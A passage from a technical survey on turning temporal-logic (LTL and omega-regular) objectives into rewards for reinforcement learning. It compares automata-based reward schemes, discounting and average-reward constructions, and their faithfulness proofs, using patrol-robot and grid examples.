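Memory does not remove the problems caused by adding up rewards. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office, A, B, C and D. A loose electrical wire blocks the direct path between A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by going from A through D and C to B and back the same way, or it can try to repair it. Trying the repair disables the robot with probability 1/5 and otherwise opens a shorter circuit. The reward machine gives a reward for every completed round.

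If each leg between neighbouring rooms takes one step and the repair takes no time, a safe round takes six steps and a short one takes four. The average reward per step is 1/6 ≈ 0.167 for the safe policy and 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2 for the risky one. With discounting, the risky policy earns at least 20% more for every discount factor γ. The reward therefore favours the risky policy, which has a one-in-five chance of failure, even though the machine tracks everything that matters about the patrol.

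### From a formula to a reward on finite runs

Writing a reward machine by hand becomes error-prone as tasks grow. Most methods for LTL tasks instead translate the formula into an automaton, combine the automaton with the environment and assign rewards in the combined model, as Shao (2025) describes in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*. The simplest case is an episodic task, where every trace is finite.

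On a finite trace, F goal ∧ G ¬crash means that the agent reaches the goal during the episode and never crashes.

1. Translate the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a monitor that reads the labels and has exactly one next state for each. Here it needs three states: "not there yet", "goal reached" and "crashed". The label "goal" moves the monitor from the first state to the second, and "crash" moves it to the third, which it never leaves. Only "goal reached" is accepting.
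2. Form the product of the environment and the monitor. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and a monitor state. An action leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′) if q′ is the state that the monitor enters from q on reading the labels of s′, and with probability 0 otherwise.
3. Pay 1 at the end of the episode if the monitor is in an accepting state, and 0 in every other case. Do not discount.

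The return is now 1 on every run that satisfies the formula and 0 on every other run. Its expected value is therefore the probability that a run satisfies the formula, as *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* shows. The designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

If every episode stops at step H, the state must also include the time. The charging robot from the earlier example should take the sure route when it has 100 steps left, but with 50 left only the shortcut can succeed. With 50 squares, three monitor states and H = 100, the product has 50 × 3 × 101 = 15,150 states. Translating a formula into an automaton can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length, though existing tools need only milliseconds for typical tasks.

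The same paper tried the method in games with several learning agents. In a pursuit game with three players, the best agent for a formula of this form reached its goal without a collision in 97.5% of new episodes.

### Büchi and Rabin automata

A Büchi automaton can monitor an infinite run, which has no last step at which to check the monitor. It marks some of its transitions as accepting, and it accepts a trace if accepting transitions occur infinitely often. The patrol robot's task, G ¬stairs ∧ G F one ∧ G F two, needs three monitor states: "needs room 1", "needs room 2" and "fallen". Entering the needed room switches the monitor between the first two states, and the switch on entering room 2 is accepting. The label "stairs" sends the monitor to "fallen", after which no accepting transition can occur. The monitor thus encodes the safety part of the task as a trap and the liveness part as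 a transition that must keep occurring.

In the product, the hall appears once with "needs room 1" and once with "needs room 2". A policy that depends only on the current product state can therefore choose the correct turn in both cases.

This automaton is deterministic, but some omega-regular properties, including the pendulum's task F G up, have no deterministic Büchi automaton. Suppose F G up had one. A pendulum that stays up for ever satisfies the task, so the automaton must take an accepting transition after finitely many steps. If the pendulum falls just after that transition and then stays up for ever, it still satisfies the task, so the automaton must take another accepting transition after the fall. Repeating this produces a trace with infinitely many falls and infinitely many accepting transitions, which the automaton accepts even though the trace violates F G up.

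Deterministic Rabin automata can recognize every omega-regular property. Each automaton has one or more pairs (Bᵢ, Gᵢ), where Bᵢ is a set of bad transitions and Gᵢ is a set of good ones. It accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, the bad transitions occur only finitely often and the good ones occur infinitely often. For F G up, one pair is enough, where B contains every transition on which the pendulum is down and G contains every transition on which it is up.

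### Accepting end components

The product also turns an infinite task into a question about reaching a place. An end component is a set of product states, with a choice of allowed actions in each, that satisfies two conditions:

- the allowed actions never lead out of the set, whatever happens at random;
- the agent can get from every state in the set to every other by allowed actions.

Under any policy, the states and actions that occur infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. An end component is accepting for a Büchi automaton if it contains an accepting transition, and for a Rabin automaton if it contains something good and nothing bad for at least one pair. Once inside an accepting end component, an agent can satisfy the property with probability 1 by trying all the allowed actions again and again. The highest probability of satisfying the property is therefore the highest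 probability of reaching an accepting end component.

For the patrol robot, one such component contains both rooms and the hall, and allows the robot to cross only through the hall. The landing is not part of it, because each crossing of the landing has a 1% chance of leading down the stairs and out of the component.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* explains that rewarding the agent for being in an accepting end component fails because the component can contain a smaller end component that is not accepting. The patrol robot could again collect the full reward by stepping back and forth between room 1 and the hall. Finding the components also requires knowing which transitions are possible, though not their exact probabilities, and a learning agent does not start with this knowledge. A reward that depends only on the automaton's good and bad transitions avoids that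 requirement.

### The first reward scheme and its counterexample

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) proposed the first scheme of this kind in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*. They form the product of the Markov decision process and a deterministic Rabin automaton, then choose one of the automaton's acceptance pairs. The agent receives a positive reward for each visit to the pair's good set, a negative reward for each visit to its bad set and 0 elsewhere, and these rewards are discounted. The designer repeats the learning for every pair, then checks whether any of the resulting policies satisfies the formula with probability 1.

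According to their theorem, if some policy succeeds at the task with probability 1, then for at least one pair, maximising the return yields such a policy, provided the discount factor γ is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. Intuitively, a high γ makes the agent keep returning to the good set, while the penalty makes it stop visiting the bad one.

Hahn and colleagues showed in 2018 that the theorem is false. Their counterexample is a grid of two rows and two columns, with the task

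(F G g₀ ∨ F G g₁) ∧ G ¬b.

The other cell in the start's row is labeled g₀, the other cell in its column is labeled g₁, and the diagonally opposite cell is labeled b. In every cell the agent can rest, which keeps it there, or go, which moves it to the other cell in the same row with probability p and to the other cell in the same column with probability 1 − p.

The right policy is to go once and then rest. The agent lands on g₀ or g₁, and staying on either satisfies the formula, so this policy succeeds with probability 1. But the Rabin automaton has one acceptance pair for g₀ and another for g₁, and the designer chooses the pair before the agent lands.

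Suppose the rewards come from the pair for g₀. If the agent lands on g₁, resting there is a failure by the standard of this pair. The agent earns more by going again, although this takes it to b with probability p and back to the start only with probability 1 − p. Let x be its chance of ending up on g₀. Then

x = p + (1 − p)² · x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p).

By the same calculation, the policy learned from the pair for g₁ succeeds with probability 1/(1 + p). With p = 0.5, both policies succeed with probability 2/3, and for every p strictly between 0 and 1, both succeed with probability less than 1. Raising γ or the penalty does not help. The agent leaves a cell where it has already succeeded because the reward is based on only one of the two ways to succeed.

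### Automata that let the agent guess

Büchi automata have no pairs to choose between, but only nondeterministic ones can express every omega-regular property. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same label, and it accepts a trace if at least one series of choices leads to acceptance. In the product, the agent makes these choices as extra actions.

For F G up, the monitor starts in a waiting state. At any step, the agent may declare that the pendulum will never fall again, which moves the monitor to a second state. In that state, every step with the pendulum up is accepting, and a single fall leads to a trap. The agent loses nothing by waiting, so it can first bring the pendulum into a part of the environment where it can keep the pendulum up forever, and then declare.

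Other automata force the agent to guess future events that it cannot yet see. Every trace satisfies the formula X heads ∨ X ¬heads, so the satisfaction probability is 1 whatever the agent does. But an automaton for this formula might require the agent to choose between "heads next" and "not heads next" before a fair coin toss. In the product, no policy could then succeed with probability greater than 0.5.

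In *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "good for MDPs" for automata that avoid this problem. An automaton is good for MDPs if, in every finite MDP, the highest probability of acceptance in the product equals the highest probability of satisfying the property in the MDP itself. The product's probability can never be higher, since every accepted run satisfies the property, but it can be lower, as in the coin example.

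Limit-deterministic Büchi automata are a common source of suitable monitors. They have an initial part and a deterministic final part, which contains all the accepting transitions and which the monitor never leaves once it enters. This structure alone is not enough, because the coin automaton has it too, so Hahn and colleagues translate formulas in particular ways that also guarantee the equality. Their 2019 paper shows that automata outside the limit-deterministic class can also be good for MDPs, and that using them can make learning considerably easier.

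With such an automaton, the agent in the two-by-two grid can wait to see whether it lands on g₀ or g₁ before committing to either. A fixed reward for every accepting transition can still mislead the agent, just as rewarding every success favoured the fast policy over the steady one.

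## Discounted rewards for goals that must be met again and again

A fixed reward for every accepting transition favours frequent success, although a Büchi automaton requires only that successes never stop. In 2018, Hahn and colleagues proposed a construction that removes this preference by rewarding the agent only once.

### A random end to the run

The construction takes the product of the environment and a suitable Büchi automaton, together with a number ζ (zeta) strictly between 0 and 1.

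1. Add a target state t, which the agent can never leave.
2. Redirect every accepting transition to t with probability 1 − ζ. With probability ζ, the run continues as before.
3. Pay 1 for reaching t and 0 for everything else, and do not discount.

The designer can do this without knowing the transition probabilities, by tossing a biased coin after each accepting transition and ending the run if it lands heads. A policy's return is now its probability of reaching t, which we call its score.

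A run with k accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1 − ζᵏ, and a run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1. The time between accepting transitions does not affect these probabilities. For every ζ, the steady policy therefore scores 1 and the fast policy scores 0.5, which are their satisfaction probabilities.

The patrol robot's monitor has an accepting transition each time the robot enters room 2 after room 1. A robot that patrols by the hall does this for ever and scores 1. A robot that uses the landing eventually falls, but it may reach t first. Its score x satisfies

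x = 0.99 · (1 − ζ + ζ · 0.99 · x),

because the robot must survive the crossing to room 2, and then either the run ends or the robot must also survive the way back. The score is about 0.33 for ζ = 0.99 and 0.05 for ζ = 0.999, although the satisfaction probability is 0. The hall still has the higher score for every ζ. With ordinary discounting, it had the higher return only for γ above 0.99.

For an F goal, a policy's score equals its satisfaction probability for every ζ, because the usual monitor has no accepting transition before the goal is reached and one at every step afterwards. In the four-state environment that Alur and colleagues used for their theorem, waiting scores 1 even if the door opens only once in a billion steps. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns discounted rewards in an unchanged environment.

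### Why a large enough ζ is faithful

The proof by Hahn and colleagues compares a policy's score p with its satisfaction probability a. If a policy takes one fixed action in each product state, a run in the product eventually enters, with probability 1, a closed set of states, which it never leaves and in which it visits every state again and again. If the set contains an accepting transition, the run succeeds, and in the modified product it reaches t with probability 1 because it gets infinitely many chances. If the set contains none, the run fails and can no longer reach t.

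Successful runs therefore always count in full. The score can be wrong only for runs that pass accepting transitions on the way to a set without any, since these may end in t before they fail. A run that passes k accepting transitions on the way does so with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ). Averaging over all runs gives

a ≤ p ≤ a + (1 − ζ) · f,

where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run enters a closed set. This number is finite in a finite product.

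There are finitely many policies of this kind, and one of them achieves the highest possible satisfaction probability a\*. Let δ be the difference between a\* and the next-highest satisfaction probability, let F be the largest f of any of these policies, and choose ζ so close to 1 that (1 − ζ) · F < δ. Then the score of every policy that is not optimal for the property satisfies

p ≤ a + (1 − ζ) · F < a + δ ≤ a\*,

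while the best policy scores at least a\*. A policy with the highest score must therefore have the highest satisfaction probability too.

If some policy succeeds with probability 1, every ζ works. That policy scores 1, and any policy that might fail scores less, because a failing run passes only finitely many accepting transitions and so has some chance of missing t.

### Forty successes and then failure

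When no policy is certain to succeed, a low ζ can make the agent choose the wrong policy. Suppose one policy passes 40 accepting transitions and then fails permanently. Another succeeds in 20% of runs, and in the rest it fails without passing any.

| ζ | Score of forty successes, then failure | Score of true success in 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.995 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.999 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
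| Satisfaction probability | 0 | 0.20 |

At ζ = 0.99, the agent prefers the policy that always eventually fails. This preference reverses when ζ⁴⁰ exceeds 0.8, at ζ ≈ 0.9944. The condition in the proof, 40(1 − ζ) < 0.2, is slightly stricter and requires ζ > 0.995. If the first policy had 4,000 successes before failing, ζ would have to exceed 0.99994 for the preference to reverse.

Safety properties are the worst case for this construction. The monitor for G ¬stairs has an accepting transition at every step until the robot falls, so the run can end after any step. The score is then 1 − ζ times the ordinary discounted return with γ = ζ and a reward of 1 for each safe step. At ζ = 0.99, a robot that stays on the landing, with a 0.0001 risk of falling per step, scores 0.99, while one that takes a single 10% risk to reach a safe room scores 0.9. As with ordinary discounting, going to the safe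 room scores higher only when ζ is above about 0.9991. The construction removes the preference for frequent success but does not help distinguish a failure that comes slowly from no failure at all.

### Tests on 21 small models

Hahn and colleagues tested the construction with the tool Mungojerrie on 21 models, which had between 3 and 122 states and automata with up to 25 states. In one task, the agent had to collect three kinds of coupons while incurring at most one of two kinds of penalty. For every model, the learning algorithm computed the highest satisfaction probability, and a model checker with full access to the environment confirmed it. This probability is 1 in 19 of the models, so in theory any ζ would have worked for them. The results are therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to choose ζ when even the best policy sometimes fails.

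The model "deferred" shows that the value of ζ can matter in practice even when theory allows any value. The agent chooses once between two chains of states. The first chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends where there are none, so choosing it always fails. The second has no accepting transitions along the way but ends where they recur forever, so choosing it always succeeds.

For each value of ζ, Hahn and colleagues averaged five experiments, each with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. When ζ was low, the algorithm rated both choices equally. At ζ = 0.5, for example, a run with 20 accepting transitions misses t only about once in a million times, too rarely for 20,000 episodes to show reliably. Mungojerrie chooses at random between actions it rates equally, so the satisfaction probability was 0.5. As ζ rose, the estimated score of the first chain fell, and at some point Mungojerrie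 switched abruptly to the second chain, with a satisfaction probability of 1. The estimate for the first chain reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. Hahn and colleagues point out that the switch does not contradict their theorem, because the exact score of the second chain is higher for every ζ.

### Paying for every success

A high ζ delays the reward. A patrol robot that uses the hall enters room 2 once every four steps, so at ζ = 0.999 it earns its only reward after 4,000 steps on average.

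Other schemes give a reward at every success and differ in how they discount. In *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening give a fixed reward for reaching an accepting state that the agent still has to visit in the current round, and apply the same discount factor at every step. The patrol robot is then rewarded for entering the room it did not visit last. They state as a theorem that the policy with the highest return also maximises the satisfaction probability whenever the environment allows the property to be met. But with γ = 0.9, the robot's return is still nearly twice as high by the landing as by the hall. Alur and colleagues also note that the scheme is not always faithful when γ is below 1.

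Raising γ can even make the choice worse. In an example adapted from Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, action A leads to an accepting state that recurs every second step. Action B leads with probability α to one that recurs at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With a reward of 1 per visit, A earns 1/(1 − γ²) and B earns α/(1 − γ), so B earns more if

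α > 1/(1 + γ).

With α = 0.6, the agent gambles for every γ above 2/3, although A is certain to succeed.

### Separate discounts for success and for time

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use two discount factors. The agent earns 1 − γ_B in each accepting state and 0 elsewhere. Later rewards shrink by γ_B for each accepting state and by γ, which is closer to 1, for every other state. If an agent starts in an accepting state and is in one again every n steps, its return is

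(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B · γⁿ⁻¹).

The steady policy has n = 10. The fast policy has n = 1 in half of its runs and earns nothing in the others. With γ_B = 0.99, they compare as follows.

| γ | Return of the steady policy | Return of the fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

The first row is ordinary discounting. In the last row, both returns are close to the satisfaction probabilities. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that this holds for every policy in the limit, provided that both factors approach 1 and γ does so faster:

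(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0.

For example, 1 − γ_B = √(1 − γ) meets this condition. Because there are finitely many policies to compare, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every γ above it, the policy with the highest return is also optimal for the property.

They tested the method with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 on a grid of 20 cells, where the robot moved in the intended direction 80% of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. It had to reach one of several safe cells and stay there without ever entering an unsafe one. After 100,000 episodes of 100 steps each, the robot avoided the shortest route, which had a 20% chance of leading through an unsafe cell, and took a longer one that reached safety with probability 1. In a second test, a robot in a nursery had to go back and forth between a baby and a charger, avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult if the baby woke up. The formula for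 this task needed an automaton with 47 states, and the product had 940. The learned policy again followed the rules in the four automaton states that the robot visited most.

### Discounting only after a reward

The second factor is not necessary in theory. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, keep the random end from 2018 but pay 1 for every accepting transition, whether or not the run ends there. Each accepting transition leads to t with probability 1 − ζ, and a run can reach t only once, so

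probability of reaching t = (1 − ζ) · expected number of accepting transitions.

The new return is therefore the old score divided by the constant 1 − ζ, so the two rank all policies in the same order for every ζ. The agent now receives a reward at its first success instead of after hundreds.

The random termination is also unnecessary. An agent that reaches its first accepting transition is certain to pass it, but the run is still going at the second only with probability ζ, at the third with probability ζ², and so on. Rewarding successive accepting transitions in the original product with 1, ζ, ζ², … therefore gives the same expected return. Hahn and colleagues call this biased discounting because the discount applies only after a reward, not at the steps in between.

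The eventual discounting of Voloshin and colleagues works in the same way, with accepting states in place of accepting transitions. What they add is a bound on the error for any given γ, where earlier results only promised that some γ is large enough. Let O be the expected number of visits to accepting states in the failing runs of a policy. The satisfaction probability of the policy with the highest return is then below the best possible by at most

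2 · ln(1/γ) · (the largest O of any policy).

If no policy has more than 40 such visits, the loss is at most 0.08 for γ = 0.999 and 0.008 for γ = 0.9999. For γ = 0.99 the bound is 0.80, which guarantees very little.

Voloshin and colleagues tested counterfactual experiences, as used with reward machines, on automata for infinite runs, but did not compare eventual with ordinary discounting. The counterfactual experiences sped up learning in all their environments except a driving simulator. The agents also appeared to accomplish their tasks, but the researchers judged this by looking at the learned behaviour, since measuring the satisfaction probability in continuous environments is an open problem.

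The five schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | What it pays | What it discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Hasanbeig and colleagues | A fixed reward for each accepting state that is due | Every step, by γ |
| Hahn and colleagues, 2018 | 1, once, on reaching t | Nothing, but each accepting transition ends the run with probability 1 − ζ |
| Bozkurt and colleagues | 1 − γ_B in each accepting state | Accepting states by γ_B, other states by γ |
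| Hahn and colleagues, 2020 | 1 for each accepting transition | Accepting transitions only, by ζ |
| Voloshin and colleagues | 1 in each accepting state | Accepting states only, by γ |

Standard learning software is generally designed to use the same discount factor at every step. In *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes*, Hahn and colleagues object that the scheme with two factors does not fit such software easily, and propose a scheme that does, with a single parameter and frequent rewards. Alur and colleagues give a general conversion for factors below 1. The software uses the largest factor throughout, and the run ends with some probability in any state with a smaller factor. For γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the run would end with a probability of about 1% in each accepting state, and the reward there would rise by about 1% to compensate.

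### Equations with several solutions

Not discounting between successes creates a problem for the many learning algorithms that estimate returns with the Bellman equation. In this equation, the value of a state equals its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues show in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* that the equation can have wrong solutions when γ = 1.

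Their example has three states. From the start, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a dead end, and the agent then stays where it is for ever. With the rewards of Bozkurt and colleagues and γ = 1, the equations are

V(accepting) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B · V(accepting)

V(dead end) = V(dead end).

The first equation has only one solution, 1, but any number solves the second. If an algorithm starts with an estimate of 2 for the dead end, experience there never corrects it, and the agent chooses the dead end because 2 is greater than 1.

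Xuan and colleagues prove that, for a given policy, the solution is unique and correct if γ is below 1, or if γ = 1 and the value is 0 in every closed set without accepting states. A learning algorithm has no list of the states in these sets, but if it stores its estimates in a table, it can start every entry at 0. The entries for these sets then stay at 0 under a fixed policy, because the algorithm updates them only from one another. With a neural network, the estimates may not stay at 0, because training on one state can change the estimate for another.

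Correct values may also fail to identify a correct policy. Hahn and colleagues (2018) describe a product with one state and two actions. Both actions lead back to that state, but only one is accepting. Both have the value 1, because an agent that takes the non-accepting action can still take the accepting one next time, but an agent that always takes the non-accepting action never succeeds. Mungojerrie therefore chooses at random among the best-rated actions, so the agent takes the accepting one infinitely often.

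A γ slightly below 1 solves both problems, but delay then lowers the value again. Suppose the door in the waiting room opens once in a million steps on average. With γ = 0.99999, the value of waiting is only about 0.09, so the agent prefers to go even if going works only half the time. With γ = 1, waiting has its correct value of 1, but the algorithm has to distinguish this solution from the wrong ones.

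### A threshold that depends on unknown probabilities

As Alur and colleagues point out, the sufficient ζ in the 2018 construction and the sufficient γ in the scheme with two discount factors both depend on the unknown transition probabilities. No fixed ζ is large enough for every environment. Suppose a policy has a small chance r of failing for ever after each success. Counted from its first success, its score is

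(1 − ζ) / (1 − ζ(1 − r)),

which approaches 1 as r approaches 0, although the policy is certain to fail in the end. With ζ = 0.999 and r = 0.001, the score is 0.5, so the agent would prefer this policy to one that truly succeeds 20% of the time. In practice, designers choose a high default value and hope that it is high enough.

Alur and colleagues left open whether any translation of LTL into rewards avoids this dependence. The later translation to average reward with a reward machine avoids it. Kazemi and colleagues also report that their average-reward method outperformed discounted methods on benchmarks with never-ending tasks.

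### Nearly optimal returns and certain failure

Learning algorithms usually find policies that are only nearly optimal. Suppose the patrol robot has learned to use the hall but still takes the landing at random once in a thousand crossings. Its risk of falling is then one in 100,000 per crossing. It visits room 2 about 50,000 times on average before it falls, but it is certain to fall eventually, so its satisfaction probability is 0. Yet at ζ = 0.99 it scores 0.998 out of a possible 1. At ζ = 0.9999 its score drops to 0.83, but a robot that took the landing rarely enough would again score above 0.99.

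Voloshin and colleagues describe such policies as the "bad news" about their bound. If the agent may choose from infinitely many policies, the number of successes before failure can have no upper limit, and the bound is then infinite. They therefore consider only finitely many policies, such as those that take one fixed action in each product state. The patrol robot would then have to stop acting at random once it has learned. With finitely many policies and a large enough ζ, a small enough shortfall in return guarantees the highest satisfaction probability. How small the shortfall must be again depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

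Alur and colleagues prove that this problem with discounted rewards extends beyond one scheme. They call a reduction from a property to rewards robust if, for every permitted loss ε in satisfaction probability, there is some ε′ > 0 such that every policy within ε′ of the highest return is within ε of the highest satisfaction probability. The value of ε′ may depend on the environment. They show that there is no robust reduction from safety properties to discounted rewards if each step of the modified environment uses at most one step of the original.

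The proof compares two almost identical environments. For example, a robot on a ledge can stay or jump. In the first environment, staying is always safe and jumping is always fatal. In the second, the robot falls with a small probability δ at each step it stays, and a jump reaches safe ground with probability δ. A robot that stays forever in the second environment is certain to fall, so its best policy is to jump at once. Jumping at once is certain to fail in the first environment, where staying succeeds with probability 1.

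The reduction does not use the transition probabilities, so it produces the same rewards for both environments. A small change in the probabilities changes discounted returns only slightly. If the reduction were robust, it would also be faithful, and jumping would have the highest return in the second environment. For a small enough δ, the return from jumping would then also be within ε′ of the highest return in the first environment. But its satisfaction probability there is 0 instead of 1, which contradicts robustness.

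The argument also covers reductions in which each step of the new environment takes any bounded number of steps in the original. Alur and colleagues leave the unbounded case open, and note that such an environment would be hard to simulate because a single step could take arbitrarily long.

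## Average rewards for tasks without an end

The average reward has no discount factor, so the designer does not have to guess how close to 1 to set it.

### Why discounting and resets fit badly

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues against discounting in continuing tasks, which are not divided into separate attempts. Examples are routing internet packets and controlling the temperature of a data centre. In one of the paper's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between a route that gives a reward of 1 immediately and a route that gives a reward of 2 after a delay. If both routes take five steps and their rewards come on the first and fifth steps respectively, the second route earns twice the average reward. An agent with γ below about 0.84 still chooses the first.

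Their main objection concerns large environments, where an agent cannot store a separate action for every state and so cannot represent every policy. The usual definition of a discounted optimum requires a policy to be at least as good as all others from every state. Among the policies the agent can represent, one may be better from some states and another from other states, so there may be no best policy. Ranking policies by their return from the start state would avoid this problem, but Naik and colleagues object that a long-lived agent may never see that state again. Averaging the discounted returns over the states the agent visits in the long run gives the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so the discount factor has no effect on which policy is best.

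Resets cause a different problem. Hahn and colleagues and Bozkurt and colleagues both returned the agent to the start after every episode in their tests. But a temporal property describes one infinite run, in which the agent is never reset after a mistake.

Removing episodes changes what agents learn. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that policies learned in continuing tasks earned a higher reward rate than those learned in the matching episodic tasks, but also triggered more resets. Maximising average reward can thus favour repeated failure if each failure loses little reward. In practice, researchers also mix average and discounted criteria. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports average rewards for its continuing tasks, but its learning algorithm maximises a discounted return.

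### Reaching a goal and staying safe

Alur and colleagues proved that the obstacle they had found for discounted reward in reachability and safety tasks does not arise with average reward. For F goal, a reward machine with two memory states is enough. It gives a reward of 0 at every step until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step afterwards. For a safety property, it gives 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards.

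As with the machine for the petrol station, a policy's average reward then equals its satisfaction probability in every environment. Waiting for the door therefore earns an average reward of 1, however rarely the door opens. A robot that stays on the landing earns 0, while one that moves to the safe room earns 0.9.

### Why rare success earns too little

The same paper shows that this approach fails for G F b, "b happens infinitely often". For any reward machine that reads only labels, the proof constructs an environment in which the machine is not faithful to this property.

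1. Compare a place where b holds at every step with a place where it never holds. In either place, a machine with finite memory ends up repeating a cycle of memory states. A faithful machine must pay a higher average on every "always b" cycle than on every "never b" cycle. There are finitely many cycles, so there is a smallest gap ε between the two kinds.
2. Build a place where b happens infinitely often but rarely. Between two occurrences, the machine goes round a "never b" cycle many times. If the quiet stretches are long enough, the average reward is at most ε/2 above that of the "never b" cycle.
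3. Let the agent choose between this place and a gamble. The gamble leads to "always b" with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. If p is below 1 but close enough to it, the gamble earns more, although the other choice is certain to satisfy G F b.

More memory doesn't remove the problem, which returns when b is rare enough. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 at every step if b has happened within the last 100 steps. In a place where b is certain to happen once every 10,000 steps, the average reward is 0.01. A gamble with a 2% chance of "always b" has an expected average reward of 0.02, so the agent chooses the gamble over certain success.

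### Paying for commitment

Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states, actions and labels could do better. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that it can, for every omega-regular property. Its machine rewards the agent for committing to a way of succeeding for ever, so how often the agent succeeds does not matter.

The simpler version assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. It starts from the product of the environment and a deterministic Rabin automaton. Rewarding the agent just for being inside an accepting end component fails, so the construction uses simple accepting components, which allow exactly one action in each state. With probability 1, an agent that follows these actions visits every state of the component infinitely often and so succeeds.

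Every accepting end component contains a simple one. If a state has two allowed actions, we can keep one that lies on a path to an accepting state and delete the other, along with everything the agent can then no longer reach. Repeating this leaves one action per state.

The designer lists enough simple components to cover every state that belongs to one. If a state belongs to several, the first on the list determines its prescribed action. The machine then works as follows:

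- It pays 1 at every step that starts in a listed state and 0 at every other step.
- If the agent takes any action other than the prescribed one in a listed state, it pays 0 for ever after.

For the patrol robot, the list can contain the round from room 1 through the hall to room 2 and back. Every step of this round earns a reward of 1, including the steps in the hall. A robot that turns back to room 1 halfway breaks its commitment and earns nothing more. In the building with the extra wing, where the earlier reward favored crossing the landing, keeping to the hall now earns 1, while crossing earns at most 0.99.

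No policy's average reward can exceed its satisfaction probability, because a run that earns an average of 1 has settled in a simple component and so meets the property with probability 1. Conversely, any policy can be changed to follow the prescribed actions once it enters a listed state. Every successful run enters a listed state with probability 1, so the changed policy's average reward is at least the original policy's satisfaction probability. The highest average reward therefore equals the highest satisfaction probability.

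Some correct policies earn nothing. For example, a robot that tosses a coin in the hall visits both rooms for ever, but it earns 0 because it sometimes breaks its commitment. The translation is still faithful, because faithfulness only requires that the policies with the highest return are correct. The proof also shows that the translation is robust, meaning that a policy within 0.01 of the highest average reward is within 0.01 of the highest satisfaction probability. The robot that takes the landing once in a thousand crossings scored 0.998 under the random-end scheme at ζ = 0.99, but it earns 0 here.

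### When the designer does not know the map

If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine has to record which transitions have occurred. Suppose a robot's task is to hear a bell infinitely often. It can wait in a room where the bell may ring now and then or may be broken, or it can risk trying to reach a room where a bell rings at every step.

No fixed reward for each transition works here. A quiet step in the waiting room must have a lower reward than a step in the ringing room, because the first bell may be broken. But if that bell works and rings very rarely, waiting gives an average reward only slightly above that of a quiet step, and a gamble that is nearly certain to succeed gives a higher one. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves this with an example of the same form.

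With memory, the machine gives no reward in the waiting room until the bell has rung and the robot has returned to waiting. From then on, its record of transitions contains a component in which the bell can ring repeatedly, and every quiet step earns a reward of 1. In general, the machine computes the simple components from the transitions seen so far. It stops giving rewards when the agent breaks a commitment, but the agent can recover by discovering a new transition. An agent that settles in a component eventually sees all its transitions with probability 1, so a wrong guess about the environment's transitions cannot earn rewards forever.

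This version can be very large because it has a separate memory state for each set of transitions seen so far. With 30 possible transitions, there can be about a billion such sets. If the designer knows the map, the machine is about as small as the automaton.

The result is consistent with the theorem about G F b, as the paper points out. In that theorem, a single machine that reads only labels has to work in every environment, so there is always an environment where the stretches without b are too long for its memory. The new translation builds a different machine for each set of states and actions, and only the transition probabilities can vary afterwards. If b happens once in a cycle of 10,000 steps, every step in the cycle earns a reward of 1 because the cycle contains b.

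### Choices that the agent cannot undo

Most learning algorithms for average reward assume that the environment is communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. The product of the environment and the new machine usually isn't communicating. In the petrol station task, for example, the count of visits never goes down, so the agent can't return to a state with a lower count. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* therefore uses a series of discounted problems, with γ rising towards 1, to find an optimal policy in the limit.

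*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) avoids discounting. Like the smaller machine, its algorithm requires knowing which transitions are possible. The algorithm divides the environment into regions within which the agent can move freely and learns the best average reward in each. It then learns whether to stay in a region or leave by a particular exit. Yu and Heidt prove that, after some finite time, the policies it learns are optimal. But a single run may not visit every region, so the agent may need several runs from different starting points.

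*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) gives a method that comes close to the best "positive" policy, one that takes every action with nonzero probability. This doesn't help the patrol robot much, because a robot that always has some chance of taking the landing is certain to fall eventually.

### A reset for the monitor instead of the robot

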